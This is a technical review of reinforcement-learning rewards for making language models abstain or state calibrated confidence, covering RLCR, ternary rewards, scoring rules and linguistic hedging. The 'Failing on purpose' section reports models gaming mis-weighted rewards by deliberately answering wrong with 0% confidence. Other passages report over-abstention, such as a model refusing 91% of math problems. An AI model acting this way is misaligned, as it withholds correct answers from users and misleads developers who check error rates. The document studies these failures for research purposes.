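The measured gains were small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested it on the 31 datasets of AbstentionBench. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. TIAR had a higher F1 score than the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of the 31 datasets, and higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 where they could measure it.

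Each setting had only one training run, and the results suggest that runs vary considerably. Accuracy on FreshQA was 54% without the adjustment, 37% with the adjustment multiplied by 0.3, 56% with a multiplier of 0.5 and 55% with the full adjustment. A method that worked steadily would be unlikely to do badly only at 0.3. TIAR adds almost no computation to GRPO, but these results don't show that it works better than the standard reward.

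### Telling knowledge from caution

A model could make fewer errors by declining more questions at random, so a drop in wrong answers doesn't by itself show that training taught it to recognise what it doesn't know. The share of attempted answers that are correct is a better measure, because random refusals would leave it unchanged.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments without documents, this share rose from 38% to 60% for Llama after training with the ternary reward. Llama declined almost as many questions after R-Tuning, but the share was only 37%, so its refusals were hardly better than random on average. For Qwen, the share rose from 27% to 59% with the ternary reward and to 46% with R-Tuning.

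For Llama, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose within each test, so the average didn't rise just because the model declined more questions on the hardest test. On NaturalQuestions, which it hadn't trained on, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while correct ones barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.8%. Refusing at random would have removed many correct answers too, unless the model had also become more accurate. Some of the improvement could come from better answers, which this measure doesn't separate from better choices about when to answer.

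The mathematics results of Jha and colleagues look much more like random refusal. After training with R-Tuning labels and then reinforcement learning, Granite got 21.3% of answers right and 33.7% wrong when abstaining earned −0.5, but 1.9% right and 2.0% wrong when abstaining earned 0. The higher reward removed 94% of the wrong answers, which would look like a large improvement to a developer who checked only the error rate, but it also removed 91% of the correct ones.

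To find out how many correct answers a cautious model withholds, researchers could require it to answer the questions it had declined. Comparing it with a model trained on the binary reward, which answers almost everything, gives a rough estimate. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the binary Llama model answered 5.7 percentage points more of the questions correctly, and the ternary one declined 48.5% of them. If the ternary model could have matched the binary one's accuracy, about 12% of its abstentions withheld a correct answer. The same calculation for the ternary Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained gives 40%. If the two models had declined questions at random, the figures would be about 37% and 56%, so both chose what to decline better than chance, but the second was far too cautious. The second model may never have learned to give some of the missing answers, because it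 abstained too early in training.

Tests on unrelated tasks can also reveal a general tendency to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested their Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, whereas the original model solved 83.0%. The ternary model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, which is strong evidence that it had not learned to abstain on every kind of question.

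The result doesn't hold for every task or training run. On BIG-Bench Hard, which consists largely of reasoning puzzles, Gao and colleagues' ternary Llama model declined 28.1% of questions, up from 2.1% before training, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. KARL declined fewer, 11.3%, and answered 62.5% correctly, while wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 26.2%.

A high F1 score on AbstentionBench is weaker evidence, because a model can get one by recognising faulty questions even if it can't identify which facts it is missing.

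Even a model that passes all these tests has learned only one threshold for declining to answer. A reward of 1, 0 and −1 doesn't teach the model to distinguish an answer with a 55% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance, because the model should give both. A user who needs 90% certainty can't tell from the model's decision to answer whether the answer meets that standard, and a developer who wants that threshold would have to train the model again or vary the penalty during training.

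## Rewards that score the confidence a model states

A model that states a reliable probability with each answer can serve people with different thresholds. Someone who needs 90% certainty can ignore every answer below 90%, while someone who is merely curious can read them all. To train such a model, developers can build a proper scoring rule into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a version that several later studies build on, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is the binary reward minus the Brier score:

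R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the binary reward averages p and the Brier score averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives an expected reward of

p² − (q − p)².

Stating the true probability removes the second term and earns p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the rewards are:

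| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states its confidence honestly, while one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score but earns nothing.

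RLCR counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it can't earn more than zero. This trains the model to answer and state low confidence when it is unsure, rather than abstain. The reader or a program must then decide what to do with an answer given at 10% confidence.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of source text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had good reason for doubt. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. They used GRPO but omitted its division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found can push forecasts to extremes.

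The table compares RLCR with a binary reward on HotpotQA and on six datasets the model hadn't trained on. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
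| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE), with accuracy about one point lower. The binary reward also lowered ECE, from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model became more accurate. The model trained with that reward stated 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers, and its AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

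An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to one of these questions, its stated confidences often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right. The average also hides differences between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, every method got roughly 90% right, so the model trained with the binary reward looked well calibrated just by always stating high confidence.

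The model's written analysis of its uncertainty explains only a small part of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the binary-reward model to write a similar analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. A developer who wants short responses could drop the analysis and keep most of the improvement.

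They also trained a model with a three-level reward, which gave half a point for abstaining. To measure its calibration, they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. This is consistent with the earlier point that such a reward teaches a model one threshold but little about the probabilities above or below it.

ECE was also lower with RLCR in tests of other models and subjects, though the size of the difference varied. With OLMo 2 7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 with the binary reward and 0.09 with RLCR. With the newer Qwen3 8B, it was 0.36 with the binary reward and 0.23 with RLCR. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.26 with the binary reward and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same (72.9% and 72.7%).

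In one variant of the mathematics training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 before using RLCR. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. The model often found the right answer while reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer, as if every question were a maths problem. Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

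### From a stated penalty to a scoring rule

The open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests could also be used for training. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this at ByteDance in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They included a confidence threshold t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, in every training prompt. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3 4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the AIME 2024 competition.

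The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, although the rule called for abstaining more as the threshold rose. It declined too many problems even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often got fewer right than a model trained with a binary reward. Its errors became rarer during training, but its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the stated threshold rose.

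Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. Their training algorithm, GRPO, may also have contributed. It normally divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. As described earlier, this cancels the size of the penalty in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, and it does the same in a group with only right and wrong answers. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with all three kinds of response, so the model may have had few chances to learn what the threshold meant.

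They then stopped asking the model to apply the threshold. In the new version the model states a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below t. The reward for q is the average score over all possible thresholds. This is easiest to calculate with the equivalent scoring in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there are two cases:

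- For thresholds below q, the program shows the answer. These make up a share q of all thresholds, so they add q to the average if the answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong.
- For thresholds above q, the program abstains and earns t. This adds (1 − q²)/2, whether or not the answer is correct.

Wu and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, which means doubling the total and subtracting 1. A correct answer then earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so RLCR is equivalent to an exam with a penalty for errors in which candidates state their confidence before learning the size of the penalty.

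Giving more weight in the average to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a reward based on logarithms, which punishes confident errors more severely than equal weighting does.

### Results on mathematics and facts

Wu and colleagues tested the new reward on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They also tried a method that needs no stated confidence. The PPO algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward for each response. With a binary reward, that prediction is an estimate of the probability of being correct. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE:

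| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Binary reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The small model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than that of much larger models did, though it solved fewer problems. The researchers only prompted the larger models, which date from 2025, to state their confidence. The comparison therefore shows how much this kind of training can add, but not how a large model would do with it.

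Wu and colleagues also applied every confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and calculated how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved over answering everything. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.80 with the Brier-type reward, 0.10 with the binary reward and 0.21 for GPT-5. The logarithmic reward had a higher gain, 1.10, but a lower AUROC, 0.854. The gain doesn't count correct answers that the program withholds, so it can favour a model that states low confidence too often.

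Training on mathematics also improved the model's calibration on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%, but its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence fell from about 88% to 52%, which is still far too high for answers that are nearly always wrong. The critic transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.665.

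The abstract describes this calibration error as on par with those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matches Gemini's 0.451, but the errors for Grok 4 and GPT-5 were lower, at 0.307 and 0.098. Gemini also reached its score differently, by getting 54.5% of the questions right while stating close to 100% confidence.

Even well-calibrated confidence may not help to choose between different answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that produces one right and one wrong answer and assigns 50% to both. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick the right answer. In practice, stated confidence can help a little. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

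### Confidence in each step

A single confidence score gives little indication of where a long solution might be wrong, so Wu and colleagues trained a version that splits its solution into steps and states its confidence in each one. A program can then highlight doubtful steps, but it doesn't delete them because later steps often depend on them.

The training data show only whether the final answer is right, so the step confidences have to be combined into one number for the reward to score. One option is to multiply them. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which may be about right even if 80% is too high for most of the steps. The other option is to take the lowest confidence. The solution then gets 11% only if the model gives 11% to the weakest step, so the model has to find that step.

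GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. On BeyondAIME, AUROC for individual steps was 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with multiplication and 0.788 after training with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much lower calibration error than either trained model (0.130, against 0.311 and 0.258), mostly because 89% of its steps were correct. Its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

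The critic's estimate was no use for this purpose because it fell when the model reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step where it made the mistake.

### Failing on purpose

Rewards of this kind can backfire if the scoring rule counts for too much. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the Brier term has a weight of k:

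R = z − k(q − z)².

If a model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 1 this is p², which is never negative. For k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. For example, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. With k = 2, a model therefore gets the most reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer, with 0% confidence, to every question it would probably get wrong.

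Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA like the one used for RLCR, and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
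| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the Brier term was doubled, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than when it was trained on correctness alone. This would be expected if the model gives up on questions it is likely to get wrong. The logarithmic score reduces accuracy more because its threshold is higher: the model gets a better expected reward by failing whenever its chance of answering correctly is below about 0.65.

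Models don't always learn the behavior this incentive encourages. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the model trained with the doubled Brier term got 31.9% of the hard questions right, almost the same as the 32.3% for the model rewarded for correctness alone. On DeepMath-103K, another such set, its accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with the logarithmic score. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score kept an accuracy of 59.5%.

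The damage can also go unnoticed because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model may give up on some questions while its overall accuracy rises during training.

When the model gave up, it sometimes abstained by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled Brier term sets the same 50% threshold for answering as a one-point penalty for errors. Developers who want a model to abstain might accept abstentions like these, but the collapse on DeepMath-103K looks like the over-abstention that three-level rewards can cause. An invented wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn as much as "Unknown", and it would mislead anyone who didn't see the confidence.

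### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, both with continuous slopes f′ and g′. A model never gains by failing on purpose or misstating its confidence if three conditions hold:

1. f′(q)/(q − 1) equals g′(q)/q at every confidence between 0 and 1. This makes honest confidence the best choice.
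2. That shared value is never positive. Higher confidence then never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

RLCR meets all three conditions because the shared value is −2 everywhere and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term changes the shared value to −4, which is still allowed, but it violates the third condition because a correct answer at zero confidence then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

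The binary reward also passes, with a shared value of 0, but it doesn't encourage honest confidence. Honesty is the only best choice if the shared value is below zero everywhere.

Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward meets these conditions if and only if it averages a penalty for errors over thresholds, with any choice of weights, and then adds one fixed amount for correct answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. The result covers both RLCR and the rewards of Wu and colleagues.

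A logarithmic score can be safe in practice if it has a weight of about 0.19 and confidence is not allowed to fall below about 0.5%. With that weight, accuracy on HotpotQA and both mathematics sets stayed close to what it was when only correctness was rewarded. In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill described a truncated logarithmic score for classroom tests.

### Leaning towards caution or confidence

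Safe rewards can differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 20 percentage points too high or too low lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. Tan and colleagues constructed other safe rewards that penalize the two errors differently. One of them gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05.

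They arranged these rewards in a range, with the binary reward at the overconfident end, RLCR in the middle and the logarithmic mixture at the underconfident end. A model that could always state its exact probability of being correct would do so under every reward in the range except the binary one. Real models state this probability imperfectly, and the reward influences whether they state it too high or too low. In tests on Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, the models generally became less overconfident as the reward moved from the binary end of the range to the logarithmic end. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses had an invalid format.

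A developer of a medical product might choose a reward from the cautious end. But a reward that meets the three conditions won't necessarily train a model well. With the logarithmic mixture, Qwen2.5 3B got 33.1% of the easy DeepMath-103K questions right. It got 51.1% right with RLCR and 53.1% with the binary reward.

### Keeping the answer apart from the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write its answer first, then held that answer fixed and trained the model only on the words that stated its confidence, q. The reward was ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, bounded to keep it finite. They compare it to a betting game in which a larger stake wins more on a right answer and loses more on a wrong one.

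On its own, this reward would encourage deliberately wrong answers, since a wrong answer with zero confidence gets the best possible score. The model can't exploit that here because the answer has already been chosen. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration, including on datasets the model hadn't trained on. They also tested the two reward corrections that Leng and colleagues proposed for preference training. On TriviaQA, these gave ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained model's 0.35. Neither correction checks whether an answer is true, which may be why they helped so little.

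Damani and colleagues directly tested the effect of holding the answer fixed. They took a model already trained with the binary reward and continued training it with the Brier score alone. When this score affected the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When it affected only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, much better than the starting model's 0.37. However, AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but very little about which of its answers were wrong.

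Ma and colleagues train both parts at once with separate rewards: the ordinary binary reward for the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward for the words that state the confidence. They separate the rewards because, as described earlier, a training step that makes an overconfident model more accurate also tends to raise its confidence. A single reward forces a trade-off between these effects.

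Ma and colleagues also changed the target for the confidence. A single response is either right or wrong, so its outcome is a noisy estimate of the probability that the model is correct. The share of correct responses in a group answering the same question is more stable. If three of eight are correct, that share gives a target of 37.5%. But it gives the same target for all eight responses, and a model might have good reason to trust one more than the rest. They therefore combine the group's share with the outcome of the individual response.

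On five sets of mathematics problems, their method lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen3 8B from 0.435 before training to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. According to Tan and colleagues, the calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule because it is based on the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. Measuring accuracy as the share of correct answers in a group reduces this problem. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a reward based on the absolute difference from that single outcome would favour stating 0%, while one based on the share correct among eight such answers would favour about 25%.

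### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR was 4.3% less accurate than their own method, whereas Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss compared with the binary reward. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) offers a further comparison. It tested several rewards on models trained on mathematics:

| Model and reward | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | ECE |
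|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, binary | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by about 2 points for Qwen, more than 7 points for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and less than 1 point for Qwen3 8B.

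The shape of the reward may explain part of it. At confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. A model that honestly states 10% confidence on a hard problem therefore earns only 0.2 points more for solving it than for failing, compared with 1 point more under the binary reward. Unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, training reinforces the model's rare successes on hard problems much less, though these are often the most useful successes to learn from.

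RL-ARC has the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound, in addition to its confidence in its answer. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The aim is for a model that has noticed a flaw in its reasoning to state less confidence in its answer.

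In Qwen2.5 7B, only the penalty for wrong answers improved calibration. Used alone, it lowered ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.20 to 0.15. The penalty for correct answers raised accuracy from 46.0% to 47.5% but did not improve ECE, which was 0.21.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come from the reward favoring understated confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. The reward would then not be a proper scoring rule, but understating confidence lowers ECE in a model that is otherwise overconfident, as these models are on unfamiliar questions.

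### Several answers with a probability each

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3 8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model answers tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) and bronchitis (30%). The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three.

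On a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be correct, this model listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case. Three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR together contained an average of 0.65, because they often repeated each other. The model's list also used fewer than half as many words as the three responses. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model's diagnosis. Both models' confidence in these diagnoses was very well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.01 and 0.02.

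The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, as in the medical example. On these questions the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far below 100%. Lower confidences would have received a higher reward, but the model didn't produce them often enough during training to learn this.

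### Scoring rules without reinforcement learning

A scoring rule can also be the loss in supervised training. Tan and colleagues describe ConfTuner, which fine-tunes a model on a version of the Brier score for a fixed set of confidence levels. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to writing "90%" and a 40% probability to writing "50%". If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5², or about 0.59. This loss determines exactly how each probability should change, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample a confidence, score it and adjust. But accuracy is a secondary goal of ConfTuner, so it doesn't replace the training that teaches a model to reason.

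In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for models that choose from a fixed list, such as which department should handle a court letter. The correct choice is known in training, so they apply the scoring rule directly. They argue that this leads to the same optimum as a reinforcement learning reward but avoids the noise of sampling. This is harder with a chatbot's open-ended answers, because the model has to write each answer before anyone can mark it, and its answers change during training.

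All of these methods need a checker to mark the answers, and the checker's mistakes affect what the model learns. If it wrongly rejects a tenth of correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time earns the most reward by stating 81% confidence. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by using mathematics or short factual questions with known answers. Longer text is harder to check, although Tan and colleagues mention a method, LoVeC, that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether the sentence is judged true.

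The language models trained in these experiments are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may have better information about their own errors, which would make honest confidence easier to learn. They may also be better at finding flaws in a reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model's size partly determines whether it learns to fail on purpose.

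## Whether trained caution reaches ordinary answers

Most people who use a chatbot never ask for a probability or mention a penalty for guessing. The RLCR experiments scored a probability that the prompt asked for, and the models trained with three-level rewards were usually offered "I don't know" as an option. A model could do well under either reward and still write a biography in which every sentence sounds equally confident.

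The evidence from ordinary prompts is mixed. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions without being told how its answers would be scored. But R1-Distill almost never declined, although its stated confidence on familiar trivia was well calibrated. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers.

### Answers with many claims

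Most of these tests use questions with one short answer. Abstaining is less suitable for a long answer, which can mix correct and incorrect claims. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. On average 18 will be right, but there is only a 12% chance that all 20 are. "I don't know" would withhold the correct claims too, and a single confidence of 12% for the whole text wouldn't help a reader find the wrong ones.

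The theory of errors in pretraining doesn't cover this case. For hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues count a text as an error if it contains any falsehood, so this biography would count as an error 88% of the time. They acknowledge that responses with several vague claims make hallucination hard to define and measure, and avoid the problem by analysing an abstract set of errors.

Whether a doubtful claim is worth including depends on how the grader combines claims into a score. If the score is the number of correct claims, adding one with a 30% chance of being right raises the expected score by 0.3, so padding is rewarded just as guessing is. If the score is the share of claims that are correct, adding that claim to ten others that are each 90% likely to be right lowers the expected score from 90% to about 85%. But adding a claim that is 85% likely to be right would also lower this score,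 and the safest biography might be a single sentence. If each correct claim earns one point and each wrong claim loses L points, a claim is worth including when its chance of being right exceeds the usual threshold, L/(1 + L), regardless of the other claims.

None of these graders rewards a model for saying "probably" where it is warranted. To train a model to hedge the right claims, developers need a reward that depends on the wording.

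### Scoring what a reader takes from an answer

Two methods from 2024 did this by scoring an answer's effect on a reader. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. Their training has two steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write long answers that include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." or "I am certain that...".
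2. Reinforcement learning then strengthens answers that help a reader forecast the answers to related questions.

Suppose a claim that a scientist studied in Vienna is 80% likely to be true, and a reader of the scientist's biography must forecast whether it is. If the biography states the claim plainly, the reader might forecast 95%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better). If it states the claim with its 80% probability, the reader would forecast 80%, which gives 0.16. If it omits the claim, the reader might forecast 50%, which gives 0.25. Rewarding a model for the accuracy of the reader's forecasts therefore encourages it to keep a useful but uncertain claim and mark it as uncertain, which a penalty for wrong claims doesn't.

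Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way. In both automated and human evaluations, its long answers were about as accurate as those of strong models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. The accuracy comparison matters because vague text can also produce calibrated forecasts, just as a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days.

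The second method, *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), uses two language models. The speaker answers a question, and a simulated listener accepts or rejects the answer. Preference training then shifts the speaker towards answers that the listener accepts when they are right and rejects when they are wrong.

A confident wrong answer may fool the simulated listener, as it can fool a human rater. But the researchers know the correct answer, so fooling the listener counts against the speaker.

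If the speaker scores 1 point when the listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, and −1 otherwise, an accepted answer has an expected score of 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being correct. A rejected answer has an expected score of 1 − 2p. The speaker should therefore sound convincing when p is above 50% and doubtful when it is below. A one-point penalty for errors sets the same threshold and also gives the model no reason to distinguish between levels of confidence above 50%.

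Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and 70B on TriviaQA, and all three became better calibrated, as judged by the simulated listener. Human judges accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the training and about as many right ones. Truthfulness also rose considerably on TruthfulQA, which the models hadn't trained on. The models also abstained more often, presumably because "I don't know" reliably makes a listener reject an answer that would have been wrong.

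These results show that training can change wording in a way that helps real readers. But the models tested are now far behind the leading ones, and the questions in LACIE had short answers. Both methods also depend on the simulated reader. If that reader treats "I believe" as a sign of doubt and most people don't, the model will learn to express doubt in words that most people don't read as doubtful.

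### Hedges that match the model's own uncertainty

Later work has mostly compared hedges with the model's internal uncertainty, which doesn't require anyone to know whether a claim is true. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses definitions that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model's confidence in a claim depends on how often it contradicts the claim when asked the same question repeatedly. The claim's decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it on the basis of the wording alone, which the researchers estimate with another language model. A response is faithful to the extent that the two match:

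faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims.

A model might make three claims in a response, with 95%, 60% and 30% confidence. If each sounds 95% certain, the gaps are 0, 0.35 and 0.65, and faithfulness is 0.67. If the model hedges the second and third claims so that they sound 60% and 40% certain, faithfulness rises to 0.97.

The usual summary measure, cMFG, averages faithfulness across confidence levels to keep a model that is confident about nearly everything from scoring well by never hedging. A score of 1 is perfect, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes 0.5 as the score when a model's decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording is only weakly related to their uncertainty.

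A score of 0.7 could come from hedging more often, without hedging the right claims. If every level of confidence from 0 to 1 counts equally, a model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, one that always sounds half certain scores 0.75, and one that picks its level of decisiveness at random scores 0.67. In all three cases, how much the model hedges is unrelated to how confident it is.

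Faithfulness is also different from accuracy. If a model gives the same false answer every time, its confidence is close to 100%, so the faithful way to write the answer is without a hedge. The measure exposes answers that sound more certain than the model's confidence supports. To protect readers from confident errors, the model's confidence must also match how often its answers are correct.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) turns the same idea into a training method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes these steps:

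1. The model answers each training prompt many times, and the agreement between its answers gives a confidence for each claim.
2. A fixed table converts that confidence into a hedge, such as "possibly" or "likely", or into a phrase to put after the claim.
3. If the method uses a hedge within the sentence, a second language model rewrites the claim to include it naturally.
4. The original model is fine-tuned on its own answers with the hedges added.

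The training is meant to change the model's wording without changing what it claims. If 70% of the model's answers name one city and 30% name another, it should still name the second city 30% of the time, but with a stronger hedge. On factual questions, the training made the model's hedges match its confidence substantially better and preserved accuracy.

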